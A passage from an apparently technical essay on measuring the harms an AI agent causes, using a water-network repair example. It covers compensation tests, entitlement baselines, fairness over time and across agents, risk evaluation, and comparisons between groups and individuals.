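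The test also measures gains and losses in money, as conventional cost-benefit analysis does. A poor household will usually accept less money than a rich one for the same loss of wellbeing, because it needs the money more. An agent that minimised the hypothetical compensation it owed would therefore tend to impose losses on poor households rather than rich ones. *Right Numeraire or the Just Weights* compares the main alternatives to unweighted cost-benefit analysis and finds that all of them give more weight to people who are worse off.

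The economist Tibor Scitovsky also showed that the test can approve both a change and its reversal. Suppose one plan gives household A two units of water and household B one unit of electricity, while another gives A one unit of water and B two of electricity. Each household would rather have one unit of each than two of the same. Switching from the first plan to the second passes the test, because B could give A a unit of electricity, leaving A better off than before and B no worse off. Switching back also passes, because A could give B a unit of water. An agent following the test could switch back and forth forever and count every switch as an improvement. Scitovsky proposed requiring that a change pass the test and its reversal fail.

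A rule that values levels also lets gains to one person outweigh losses to another, though usually at a less favourable rate. If A and B both start at 10, the square-root rule would accept taking everything from A once B reached 40. Fleurbaey and Zambrano show more generally that mild inequality aversion guarantees nobody a minimum. They also show that the Kolm-Pollak rule limits a person's loss to (ln 2)/κ when one other person benefits. With κ at 0.5, A can lose at most 1.39, however much B gains. Here too, the protection weakens as more people benefit, and with 99 beneficiaries the limit is 9.2. A household that starts with less than the limit has no protection, which Fleurbaey and Zambrano regard as a serious disadvantage.

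### An unjust starting point

The Corn Laws restricted grain imports, so landowners lost a privilege when the laws were repealed. Any measure that starts from the existing state of affairs counts that loss as harm.

Suppose A has an illegal connection to the water main and gets 14 units of water, while B, further down the pipe, gets 6. Without the connection, each would get 10. If the agent removes it, A loses 4 units and B gains 4. A penalty that measures harm from the starting state and gives no credit for gains would be 4 if the agent removes the connection and zero if the agent leaves it alone, however long B has gone short. Using either inaction baseline instead gives the same result, because without the agent A would have kept the extra water.

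Lindner and colleagues point out that this assumes the environment is already optimised for human preferences. That is reasonable for a vase, which is probably where its owner wants it. But in a town where people's interests conflict, the existing arrangement may benefit some people by harming others.

Scoring levels helps here, since 10 and 10 have a higher sum of square roots than 14 and 6. But the scores would be the same if A had 14 because it had built a rainwater tank. To tell theft from thrift, the measure would have to compare what people have with what they are entitled to:

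harm = max(0, entitlement − resulting level)

If each household is entitled to 10, removing the illegal connection harms nobody, and leaving it in place puts B 4 short. The default utility in Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm could serve as the entitlement. Their definition would also require that the agent's choice caused the shortfall, so a drought would not count against an agent that could do nothing about it.

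Such a baseline needs a good deal of information and authority:

- Somebody other than the agent has to decide what each person is entitled to. The law is an obvious place to look, but the Corn Laws were law too.
- The entitlements have to be jointly possible. If there is only enough water for the two households to live at 8 each, entitlements of 10 can't tell the agent how to share the shortage.
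- Losses above the entitlement still have to count for something. Otherwise, the agent could wreck A's lawful rainwater tank and score no harm.
- The agent needs a separate rule about what it may do. That A has no right to the extra water doesn't give a repair agent the right to confiscate it.

The last point is a reason for most agents to be modest. The agent could report the illegal connection and let the water company decide what to do. The designer should still make sure the penalty does not count the company's correction as harm, or the agent will have a reason not to report the connection.

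### One night or four

Suppose the repairs take four nights, and each night one household loses 8. After four nights, the losses are (8, 8, 8, 8) if the agent rotates the cuts and (32, 0, 0, 0) if it cuts off A every time. A penalty computed separately each night gives both schedules the same score, because every night one household loses 8 and the other three lose nothing. The table uses the sum of squares and adds a third schedule, in which every household loses 2 each night.

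| Schedule | Each night scored separately | Totals after four nights | Running totals, scored every night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 256 | 1,024 | 1,920 |
| Rotation | 256 | 256 | 640 |
| Spread every night | 64 | 256 | 480 |

The last two columns correspond to a distinction in *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023). "Long-term fairness" depends only on the totals at the end. "Anytime fairness" depends on the running totals at every step, and "periodic fairness" on the running totals at intervals, such as every month. The paper gives the example of delivering 80,000 vaccines to two countries. One plan sends 20,000 a month to the first country for two months and then the same to the second. The other sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Both countries end up with 40,000 under either plan, but under the first plan the second country waits two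 months for any protection.

Rotating the water cuts is as fair as Spread if all four nights are certain to go ahead. If the work might stop after two nights, A and B could bear all the harm, which is a reason to check the running totals as well.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) takes a different approach, treating long-term fairness as a set of constraints that decisions must satisfy at every step. A constraint that all households lose the same amount every night would rule out cutting off a different household each night, as well as cutting off the same one repeatedly. If the crew can only work by cutting off one household at a time, no schedule would satisfy the constraint.

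Supporters of the Kaldor-Hicks test sometimes argue that compensation is unnecessary because people who lose from one policy will gain from another, so everyone benefits in the long run. Rotating who bears the harm can even out losses in this way, but someone has to arrange the rotation. If A's valve is the easiest to reach tonight, it will probably be the easiest tomorrow, and an agent that always picks the easiest valve will keep picking A. Losses from economic policy may not even out either. *Harming Irreparably*, a critique of the test, notes that the harm from financial liberalisation often fell on the most vulnerable.

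### What the agent has to remember

To rotate the cuts, the agent has to know who has already lost water. The current state of the pipes may not show this, because a household that went without water last night looks the same this morning as one that didn't. If the damage lasts, scoring levels solves part of the problem, since A's lower level records what happened, but temporary harm leaves no such record. A baseline of inaction from the previous step doesn't help, because it ignores everything the agent did earlier. Without memory, the agent could draw lots each night, but four draws would pick four different households only about 9% of the time.

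Alamdari and colleagues call fairness of this kind "non-Markovian" because one can't judge it from the current state alone. Their solution is to add a tally for each person to the state. The agent updates the tallies after every action, and the reward depends on them. Standard learning methods then work. Alamdari and colleagues also prove that a finite memory is enough only for certain measures, all of which take a limited number of values. This excludes a running total that can grow forever, though such a total causes no difficulty over a short enough period.

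Tallies slow learning because the agent has to learn what to do for every combination of them. The researchers' algorithm, FairQCM, learns more from each experience. After the agent gives somebody a doughnut, the algorithm works out what the reward would have been if the earlier tallies had been different, and trains on those imagined cases too. It can do this because it knows exactly how the tallies and the reward work.

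In the main test, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter 80% of the time, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted. The reward is the sum of log(doughnuts received + 1) over the customers, which favours an even distribution. FairQCM scored higher than agents that kept tallies but did not simulate alternatives, and higher than a neural network that had to learn what to remember. It also did best in a lending simulation with four applicants in two groups, where the aim was to give both groups the same number of loans and make a 10% profit.

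These tests show that the method can learn to take turns in small, simple settings. They concern how goods are distributed, and the doughnut formula would not work for harm, for the same reason that the geometric mean doesn't. The lending score counts loans, but a loan can itself do harm, because a borrower who defaults ends up with a lower credit rating. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) has an application closer to harm. It computes fairness over time for fraud detection, where the aim is to catch fraud while sharing the burden on customers fairly.

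### How long to remember

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose gradually reducing the weight of old entries. At each step, the agent multiplies the old tally by a factor γ below 1 and adds the new amount. With γ at 0.9, an entry loses half its weight in about 6.6 steps, and the tally cannot exceed ten times the largest single amount.

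The test had ten recipients and two resources per step, and two of the recipients could always benefit a great deal. An agent with full tallies learned to share fairly when an episode lasted up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. Agents with fading tallies learned at every length, and a γ of 0.99 worked well for both of the welfare measures tried.

This is good evidence that ever-growing totals are hard to learn from, but it doesn't show that the agent must forget. One comparison agent in the doughnut experiment stored only each person's lead over the lowest tally, and those numbers stay small as long as the agent treats people fairly. With the Kolm-Pollak rule, this simplification doesn't change the agent's choices, because subtracting the same amount from everyone's harm never changes a ranking.

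Kumar and Yeoh also defend forgetting on the moral ground that people become more forgiving over time. That doesn't entitle an agent to forgive itself on household A's behalf. With γ at 0.9, a loss of 8 counts for about 0.3 after 30 nights, even if it left someone in the household with a lasting illness. It would be better to reduce the tally at the rate the household recovers.

They also argue that perfect memory can seem unfair to those who were there before a newcomer. If Alice receives resources alone for ten steps and Bob then joins, the agent may give Bob everything until he catches up. When the tallies count harm, the newcomer suffers instead. If A, B and C have each lost 24 when a new household moves in with a tally of 0, the agent would cut off the new household for the next three nights. Fading tallies would shorten this, but the designer could avoid it altogether by starting the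 newcomer's tally at the average.

### Several agents, one household

An agent can remember all its own actions and still not know what other agents have done. Suppose four companies run separate agents for water, electricity, gas and roads, and each agent has to take 2 from some household. Each computes a squared penalty of 4 whichever household it chooses, so the penalties always total 16. If the agents choose four different households, the combined losses are (2, 2, 2, 2), and 16 is the right score. If they all choose household A, the losses are (8, 0, 0, 0), and the score should be 64.

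A shared tally would fix this. After three agents have each taken 2 from A, a fourth taking 2 from A would raise the score by 28, from 36 to 64, while taking 2 from B would raise it by only 4.

Four agents that each pick one of four households at random would all pick the same one about 1.6% of the time. Agents that rely on similar models or data may do so much more often. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes a way to measure this for automated decisions such as screening job applications. The measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' failures were independent. For example, if three systems each wrongly reject 20% of applicants, all three would wrongly reject 0.8% of them if their errors were independent. If all three wrongly reject the same 8%, the ratio is 10. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous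 Outcomes* (2023) found that deployed systems do tend to fail the same people, and that improving the models mostly did not change this. Cases that are hard for humans explain part of the pattern. Another possible cause is that many systems are built from the same few underlying models.

Work on side effects has begun to deal with several agents at once. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) considers robots that do little or no damage alone but cause trouble together, for instance by carrying large shelves through the same narrow corridor and blocking people's way. A central monitor computes a joint penalty. For each robot, it then calculates how much lower the penalty could have been if that robot had acted differently in the relevant respect, such as by carrying a smaller shelf, and it divides the blame in line with these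 differences. In a test with two real robots, this reduced the share of harmful situations from about 40% to 10%. An adaptation of the reward from *Be Considerate* did worse than no correction, at 47%.

The method divides responsibility among the agents that cause harm but does not track who bears it. In the simulations, the penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, because an eleventh robot hardly makes a blocked corridor worse. If such a penalty were applied to each corridor separately, using log(robots + 1), the total would be 1.6 for four robots in one corridor and 2.8 for one robot in each of four corridors. The penalty would therefore favor crowding the robots into a single corridor, and the people who work there would bear all the inconvenience.

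## What changes when harm is a risk rather than a certainty?

Suppose the repair agent holds a fair lottery to decide which household loses 8. An aggregation rule can use either the expected losses, which are 2 for each household, or the losses after the draw. With κ at 0.5, the Kolm-Pollak equivalent of the expected losses is 2.00, the same as for Spread. Calculating the equivalent for each possible result and then averaging gives 5.33, the same as if the agent had picked A without a lottery.

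Economists call a judgement ex ante if it starts from each person's prospects and ex post if it starts from each way things might turn out. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, points out that "ex post" is a poor name, because both kinds of judgement are made before the draw. Utilitarians can ignore the distinction, since a plain sum gives 8 either way.

### Diamond's objection and the replies

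*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) uses a lottery to challenge Harsanyi's argument for adding up wellbeing. In the version given in *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009), either Ann gets a prize or a coin toss decides between Ann and Bob. Diamond held that the toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance. Harsanyi's first premise rules out this preference because it values a lottery at the average of its results. The objection applies equally to inequality-averse ex post rules, which give a score of 5.33 whether the agent draws lots or picks A.

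John Broome replied that a fair chance is part of what a person ends up with. Losing 8 after a fair draw is different from losing 8 because your valve was the easiest to reach. If that unfairness counts as 1 more unit of harm to A, then picking A does 9 units of harm and the lottery does 8, so the example no longer conflicts with Harsanyi's premise. Fleurbaey accepts this reply for the sake of argument but leaves open how to include fairness in the figures. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber later took up that question in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, where final welfare can depend on people's earlier prospects and on what might have happened instead. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) continue this work in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*. A designer who accepts Broome's reply still has to decide how many units a fair chance is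 worth.

Other replies object to the ex ante alternative. If tossing a coin is better than giving Ann the prize, it seems that once the coin has come up for Ann, one should toss again, and so on without end. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered that decisions may depend on the past, so one toss is enough. The agent then has to remember that it has already tossed the coin.

The ex ante view faces a harder problem if the agent can either draw lots for the loss of 8 or take 2.5 from every household. The draw has the lower expected loss per household, 2 rather than 2.5. But the result scores 5.33 whichever household is drawn, so the agent knows in advance that it will rank the result below the plan it turned down. In Fleurbaey's example, a change in climate will ruin either the low latitudes or the extreme ones. If everyone's expected wellbeing stays the same, ex ante egalitarians have to call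 the change harmless, even though they would call either result a catastrophe.

Defenders of the ex ante view can say that nobody has a reason beforehand to prefer Spread to the draw. Fleurbaey thinks this agreement carries little weight because it rests on ignorance. Anyone who knew the result would see that the draw is worse than Spread for one household and better for three. Fleurbaey gives priority to what the worst-off household would want if it knew the result.

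One compromise is to use the ex post score and draw lots only when the best options tie. The agent would then never choose a plan that turns out worse than some alternative in every possible case. But this gives fair chances almost no weight. If A would lose 7.9 and anyone else would lose 8, the agent would make A bear the loss every time. Averaging the ex ante and ex post scores would give fair chances more weight, though Fleurbaey objects that such mixtures combine the drawbacks of both.

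### One household or all four

Different risks can give each of the four households the same one-in-four chance of losing 8. Under the lottery, exactly one household loses. If the risk is a fault in a shared main, either all four lose or none do. If the households have separate, independent faults, any number of them could lose.

| Risk | Expected loss of each household | Average Kolm-Pollak equivalent | Average of the squared number harmed |
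|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one loses 8 | 2 | 5.33 | 1 |
| Independent risks | 2 | 4.03 | 1.75 |
| All four lose 8, or none | 2 | 2.00 | 4 |

The Kolm-Pollak column ranks the shared disaster as better because the households end up equal whatever happens. The last column penalises large numbers of victims, so it ranks the risks in the opposite order.

Fleurbaey defends the order in the Kolm-Pollak column, using deaths instead of water. He finds it especially intuitive that a hazard certain to kill somebody is less acceptable than one that may well kill nobody. In the water example, the chance that nobody is harmed is 75% for the shared disaster, 32% for independent risks and zero for the lottery. He regards the wish to avoid catastrophes as largely an illusion. He thinks it comes from a fear that a disaster for one generation will endanger later ones, which gives no further reason to avoid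 catastrophes if the list of losses already includes those later people.

The same reasoning works for smaller disasters. Households may each be worse off when all four run dry together, because no neighbour can lend them water, and the designer should then enter a larger loss. If the loss rises to 10 per household, the shared disaster scores 2.5, still well below the lottery's 5.33. The two risks tie only when the loss reaches 21.3 per household, where the shared disaster does 21.3 units of harm on average and the lottery does 8. A designer who finds this unacceptable should choose a lower κ. With κ at 0.1, the risks tie at a loss of 10.7 per household.

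### The price of the logarithm

The ranking depends on the logarithm at the end of the Kolm-Pollak formula. Without it, the agent would average a sum of exponentials, which depends only on each household's own chances, and all three risks would tie. When harms were certain, dropping the logarithm helped by keeping the agent from neglecting further victims after one severe harm. Under risk, dropping it makes the agent too cautious. The agent would impose a certain loss of 5 on every household to remove a one-in-four chance that all four lose 8. Each household regards that chance as no worse than a certain loss of 2, and since all four would lose the same amount, there is no inequality to justify overruling them.

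Fleurbaey proves that three modest requirements rule this out:

- If one option gives a better result than another however things turn out, the evaluator ranks it at least as high.
- If everyone is sure to share the same fate, the evaluator goes by their expected wellbeing.
- If nothing is uncertain and everyone is better off under one option, that option is better.

An evaluator who meets these conditions must calculate an equally distributed equivalent for each possible result and then average them, as in the table. The plain average loss also qualifies, because it is the equally distributed equivalent for an evaluator with no aversion to inequality.

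Averaging the Kolm-Pollak score over uncertain results can make a decision depend on people it does not affect. Suppose a town has two households and κ is 0.5. The choice is whether household A loses 3 for certain or faces an even chance of losing 5 or nothing. If household B has lost nothing, the gamble scores better, at 1.89 against 2.02. If B has already lost 8, the certain loss scores better, at 6.77 against 6.83, even though A's options are the same. The rule satisfies independence from unaffected people when results are certain, but not when it is averaged over uncertain ones.

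Fleurbaey considers it a serious challenge that people who face no risk could affect which risks others should take. The dead are the clearest example, so the wellbeing of past generations could affect which risks the living should take. He also proves that a measure that ignores people with a fixed outcome whenever everyone else shares the same risk must be a weighted sum, with no aversion to inequality. His best reply is that it is reasonable to worry about falling below one's ancestors. That may be so for generations, but it gives a repair agent no reason to check what happened in another town last year.

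### Equal risks and catastrophes

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a preference for equal risks conflicts with a wish to avoid catastrophes. Suppose one of two people is certain to die. Giving each an independent one-in-two chance of dying instead would keep the expected number of deaths at one, but create a one-in-four chance that both die and the same chance that neither does. Anyone who considers only the number of deaths and favours this change must also prefer an even chance of two deaths or none to one certain death.

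*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) shows that the effect of equalizing two people's risks on the chance that both die depends on how the risks are linked. In its example, one person has a 1/2 chance of dying and another a 1/4 chance, and the risks are independent, so both die with probability 1/8. Changing each person's chance to 3/8 can leave the probability of a double death at 1/8, reduce it to zero or raise it to 3/8. The lottery for the water cut avoids any conflict between equalizing risk and preventing multiple harms, because it gives every household the same chance and still harms exactly one. An agent often controls how the risks are linked, for instance by working on one street at a time.

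When there is a real conflict, people seem to favor avoiding catastrophe. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) reports survey results on the choice between losing one life for certain, without knowing whose, and exposing N people to independent risks of 1/N each. The results suggest that a majority preferred the certain loss. The average Kolm-Pollak equivalent gives the opposite ranking.

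Bovens separates four concerns that these arguments tend to conflate. In the water network example, each concern gives a ranking of the lottery, the shared disaster, and a new plan that simply picks A.

| Concern | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Unequal results | Shared disaster first, lottery and picking A tie |
| Catastrophe | Lottery and picking A tie, shared disaster last |
| Unequal chances | Lottery and shared disaster tie, picking A last |
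| Risk to each individual | Picking A first, lottery and shared disaster tie |

The last row looks perverse, because picking A removes everyone's risk only by making A's loss certain. Bovens agrees that this would be inhumane in food safety, but thinks it makes sense in college admissions. If a college admits two of three applicants, a reliable test makes the weakest applicant's rejection certain, and most people would prefer that test to one that leaves much to chance. He thinks the right concern depends on what is at stake. People may care most about catastrophe when choosing between risks of death, and about unequal results when choosing between risks of poverty.

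Surveys can't settle the matter unless they specify the viewpoint. Healthcare Economist's *Inequality aversion and option value* (2025) quotes a study in which respondents favored equality more when they judged ex ante. The researchers had expected this result if people's answers depend more on caution about their own future than on dislike of inequality. A designer who sets κ from such answers may be measuring caution.

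### How people weigh probabilities

All the rules so far use the actual probabilities. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, ask which distribution of risk would look least harmful to people who do this. A policy gives person i a probability pᵢ of harm. The probabilities add up to a fixed total, and the perceived harm is

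Σ w(pᵢ), with w(p) = exp(−β · (−ln p)^α)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly people distort probabilities, and β sets where they switch from overweighting to underweighting. With β at 1, the switch comes at about 0.37. The table uses that value and an α of 0.5, for one household's loss shared out by a fair draw.

| Households in the draw | Actual chance | Perceived chance | Perceived total |
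|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.23 |

A draw between two households looks best. Heidari and colleagues prove that with β at 1 this holds for every α below 1 and any number of people. When the total harm is larger, the policy that looks least harmful still concentrates the risk on a limited group and exempts most of a large population. The pattern reverses for benefits. When there are few benefits, giving everyone a small chance looks best. When there are many, guaranteeing them to some people and holding a lottery for the rest looks best.

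The model is meant to explain policies that a sum of expected harm can't. The United States once left men unsure, from age 18 until they turned 26, whether it would draft them. It later drafted 20-year-olds first, using a lottery by birthday, which concentrated the risk. In some states, two people threw switches at an execution. A computer chose at random which one's syringes to use and then erased the record, so each person had a one-in-two chance of being the killer. On the benefit side, Montana guarantees some hunting permits to long-standing applicants and raffles off a few more.

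Heidari and colleagues call these examples suggestive and don't claim that policymakers reason this way. The military draft has a simpler explanation. A man who faces most of his risk in one year can plan the rest of his twenties, which helps him even if he judges probabilities perfectly. The execution teams fit the model better, because nobody ever learns who caused the death and each member is left with only a perceived chance of having done it. The model also can't distinguish the lottery from the shared disaster, because each household's chance is the same in both.

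### Norcross's three cases

Beckers and colleagues build the same idea into their measure of harm. For each possible set of circumstances, they multiply the harm to a person by the weighted probability of those circumstances, and then add up:

weighted expected harm = Σ w(probability of the circumstances) · harm in those circumstances

As written, this depends on how finely the designer describes the circumstances. With the weights from the table, household A's one-in-four chance of losing 8 counts as 2.46. If the model also records whether it rains that night, with even odds, the same risk is split into two circumstances, each with probability 1/8, and counts as 3.78. The designer can avoid this by first adding the probabilities of all circumstances that lead to the same harm.

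Beckers and colleagues use the measure on a puzzle from Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*. It concerns three events:

- One person dies prematurely.
- Five million people get moderate headaches.
- Five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

Most people think the death is worse than the headaches. They also think the headaches are worse than the risks if the risks come from driving out to buy headache medicine, and that the risks are worse than the single death if they come from poisonous gas in a city. These judgments form a circle, with each event worse than the next. In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), Norcross defended breaking the circle by accepting that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

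Beckers and colleagues deny that the reasoning is circular. They argue that people know driving from experience and treat its risk as practically zero, but overweight a frightening new risk they have only read about. The driving and gas risks therefore have different weighted harms, although their probabilities are equal. To explain why the death outweighs any number of headaches, they add that people may see the one victim as a group that suffers disproportionately.

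People judge the two cases differently mostly because they treat the driving risk as zero. The risk from the gas doesn't need extra weight, because five million one-in-a-million risks mean five expected deaths, which is already worse than one. But the drive to the pharmacy also means five expected deaths, and if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one driver dies is over 99%. The weights may explain the different judgments, but they don't show that five deaths on the road matter less.

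### Should an agent copy these weights?

An agent that makes the same kind of decision many times has a strong reason not to count a risk as worse than its expected harm. Suppose that each night every household has a one-in-four chance of losing 8, which the agent can prevent by taking 2.4 from each. The expected loss is 2, but with the weights above the risk counts as 2.46, so the agent takes the 2.4. After 100 nights each household has lost 240, when it would have lost about 200 if the agent had done nothing. People make this kind of mistake too. Beckers and colleagues cite Gerd Gigerenzer's finding that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result.

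People suffer from worrying about a risk, whether or not the worry is realistic, and Heidari and colleagues mention this as one way to interpret their notion of perceived harm. Worry is a harm like any other, so the agent should count it, but separately from the risk itself. If each household in the draw loses 0.3 through worry, the agent can add 0.3 to each household's harm and leave the one-in-four chance unchanged. The agent can then also recognize that holding the draw promptly would reduce the worry.

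Beckers and colleagues suggest that ignoring familiar risks may partly reflect what people value. Being able to drive to the pharmacy is part of a normal life, while nobody especially values living near a source of poisonous gas. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it concerns the benefit of driving rather than the probability of harm. An agent that weighs that benefit against the risk will still respond if the road becomes ten times as dangerous, whereas an agent that gives the risk zero weight won't respond unless someone changes the weight.

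They also argue that people will accept official measures of harm only if those measures stay reasonably close to how people already judge harm. This is a reason to find out what people object to and to explain decisions to them, but it doesn't make the distorted figure a better estimate of harm.

### Known and unknown victims

Picking A is troubling partly because everyone knows who will suffer. Heidari and colleagues imagine allocating one unit of harm among 100 people and giving all of it to a man called Bob. Psychologists have found that people are more troubled by harm to an identifiable victim such as Bob than by harm to a "statistical" victim, someone who will certainly be harmed but whom nobody can name yet.

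The ex ante view offers a justification that doesn't depend on any misjudged probability. Suppose the agent can either spare A a certain loss of 8 or protect 100 other households, two of which, chosen at random, would otherwise lose 8 each. Each of the 100 has an expected loss of only 0.16, so none has a complaint nearly as strong as A's. Adding up exponentials of expected losses, with κ at 0.5, gives 53.6 for A and 8.3 for the other households combined, so the agent spares A. On the ex post view, the agent should protect the 100, because two of them would otherwise each lose as much as A.

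The case for the unnamed households seems stronger, because each of the two will lose exactly what A would have lost, even though nobody knew their names in advance. Someone who compares complaints one by one can still insist that a complaint depends on the risk a person faced when the agent decided, but then the answer changes with what the agent knows.

Suppose one of the four households has a faulty valve that will cost it 8, and the agent doesn't know which. Each household's expected loss is 2, and the ex ante score is 2.00. If the agent inspects the valves and finds that the fault is A's, the score rises to 5.33, although the pipes haven't changed. An agent that minimised this score would have a reason not to inspect, even if inspecting would let it warn A. An agent that minimised the ex post score would have no such reason, because that score is 5.33 both before and after the inspection.

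## Should a measure compare groups or individuals?

Anonymous rules, which ignore who bears each harm, don't penalise the Neighbourhood plan for placing all the harm on one neighbourhood. To penalise that, a measure has to compare groups.

### A penalty for harming a listed group

The most direct proposal comes from Beckers and colleagues, who call it a collective utility model. The designer lists in advance the groups that a policy should not harm disproportionately. The agent works out each person's expected harm, with or without probability weights, and then computes

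score = sum of everyone's harm + α if a listed group is disproportionately harmed

A group counts as disproportionately harmed if its average harm is at least β above the average for the whole population.

The penalty is meant to distinguish between the two policies in the example, each of which inflicts 1 unit of harm on 1,000 people out of 100,000, for a population average of 0.01. Suppose a poor minority has 5,000 members. The first policy selects its victims at random, so the minority's average is also 0.01. The second selects all 1,000 from the minority, which raises the minority's average to 0.2. With β at 0.1, only the second policy incurs the penalty.

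The table applies the rule to the water network, with β at 1. The first set of scores treats A and B as one group and C and D as the other. The second set groups A with C (perhaps the town's owners) and B with D (perhaps its tenants).

| Plan | Losses | Grouped by neighbourhood | Grouped by ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Neighbourhood | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 8 + α | 8 |
| Concentrated | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 + α | 8 + α |
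| Everyone loses 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 16 |

When the list contains the neighbourhoods, Spread ranks first, and the Neighbourhood and Concentrated plans tie. A and B lose a total of 8 under both of those plans, and their average loss is the same however it is divided between them. When the list contains owners and tenants instead, the Neighbourhood plan receives no penalty.

The last row shows a worse problem, which is that a large α rewards levelling down. Suppose Spread is unavailable because the crew can only cut off one neighbourhood or the whole town. If α is above 8, the agent will cut off the whole town, which harms C and D and does nothing for A and B. If the agent can choose how much to take from C and D, an α of 5 is enough to make it take 2.1 from each, because that brings the gap just below 1. Beckers and colleagues suggest that α can be large enough that a policy harming no listed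 group disproportionately always beats one that does.

Because the rule uses expected harm, it would also let an agent without probability weights toss a coin to decide which neighbourhood loses 4 per household. Each household would expect to lose 2, so the rule would impose no penalty, even though one neighbourhood was certain to bear all the harm. The rule's supporters might not want this. Beckers and colleagues offer the model as a sketch and say its fairness parameters need further study.

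### Three repairs

One repair is to make the penalty grow with the gap:

score = total harm + c · (largest group average − population average)

With c at 3, Neighbourhood scores 14 and taking 4 from everyone scores 16, so the agent leaves C and D alone. In a population of n people, taking one more unit from someone outside the most harmed group adds 1 to the total and reduces the gap by 1/n. Levelling down therefore never lowers the score as long as c is below n, which is 4 here. But Concentrated also scores 14, so a graded penalty doesn't break its tie with Neighbourhood.

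Another repair keeps the original penalty but bars any option if an available alternative would harm someone less and nobody more. That rules out taking 4 from everyone when Neighbourhood is available. It doesn't rule out taking 3.9 from A and 4 from each of the others, because A loses 0.1 less than under Neighbourhood. That plan scores 15.9, so an agent with an α of 10 would still choose it over Neighbourhood. The rule prevents pure levelling down but still allows the agent to do a great deal of harm for a tiny benefit.

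The third repair is to drop the groups and apply a formula to individuals, such as the sum of the squares of their harms. This breaks the tie, and the score never improves when some people are harmed more and no one is harmed less. But Neighbourhood gets the same score as a plan that takes 4 each from A and C. This is a defect if it matters that harm follows group lines.

### What a comparison of groups adds

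According to *Inequality in political philosophy and in epidemiology* (2014), political philosophers usually ask whether one person has less than another, while epidemiologists ask whether one class or race has less than another. Philosophers need only one variable, such as welfare, but epidemiologists need two because they are looking for a correlation between health and social advantage.

Comparing groups can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing individuals. *Utility and limitations of measures of health inequities* describes a dispute about Britain. The Black report found that differences in mortality between social classes in England and Wales grew steadily from 1955 to 1972. Le Grand and Rabin compared individual lifespans without regard to class and found that inequality had fallen over the same period.

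Inequality between groups can grow while inequality between individuals shrinks. Suppose two people in one class live to 40 and 80, and two in another live to 42 and 82. A generation later, the lifespans are 60 and 70 in the first class and 70 and 80 in the second. The gap between the class averages has grown from 2 years to 10, while the gap between the shortest and longest lives has shrunk from 42 years to 20. The World Health Organization has used both approaches. According to *Scoping review of the World Health Organization's underlying equity discourses*, a WHO initiative from 1995 to 1998 defined equity by differences between groups, and WHO researchers then emphasised differences between individuals until 2003.

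Even if only individuals can suffer, a measure may still have reason to compare groups. *Social groups and normative individualism* accepts that individuals are the ultimate source of moral concern, but denies that evaluations must therefore leave groups out. Group comparisons can provide information about individuals that a list of their losses omits. *Inequalities in health* argues that these comparisons show where to direct resources and connect present differences to their history, such as slavery and segregation in the United States.

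The most practical reason for an agent to compare groups is that it rarely has a complete record of each household's losses. If A and B's neighbourhood has lost water in every previous repair, such a record would show that A and B have already had more than their share of losses. Without one, the agent can use the neighbourhood's history as a partial substitute.

A pattern in who is harmed is evidence of what caused the harm. If all 1,000 people harmed by an agent belong to one minority, somebody should check whether the agent relies on biased data. This is a good reason to monitor each group's average harm, but a weaker reason to penalise differences between the averages. An agent that shifts harm between groups until the averages match may remove the evidence without correcting the bias.

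Comparing only groups leaves out inequality within them. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* gives the example of a pollutant with local hot spots. Regulators could reduce the risk evenly across a poor population, or reduce it most for the people in the hot spots. The gap between rich and poor might shrink by the same amount either way, but the people in the hot spots would be much safer under the second policy. The paper recommends making both kinds of comparison. It also recommends reporting the size of the health benefits, because a policy could close the gap by exposing rich people to more pollution.

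In *Measuring environmental inequality*, Boyce, Zwickl and Ash (2016) applied seven measures to industrial air pollution in the 50 US states. Measures of inequality in exposure between individuals ranked the states differently from measures based on income or minority status. The researchers concluded that no single indicator was sufficient.

### Inequality between groups and within them

Some formulas split total inequality into a part between groups and a part within them. To get the part between groups, we replace each person's harm with their group's average and measure the inequality again. The rest of the total is inequality within groups. The table shows this split for the two neighbourhoods, measuring inequality by the sum of squared differences from the average loss of 2.

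| Losses | Between neighbourhoods | Within neighbourhoods | Total inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild tilt (3, 3, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A and C lose 4 (4, 0, 4, 0) | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Neighbourhood (4, 4, 0, 0) | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Concentrated (8, 0, 0, 0) | 16 | 32 | 48 |

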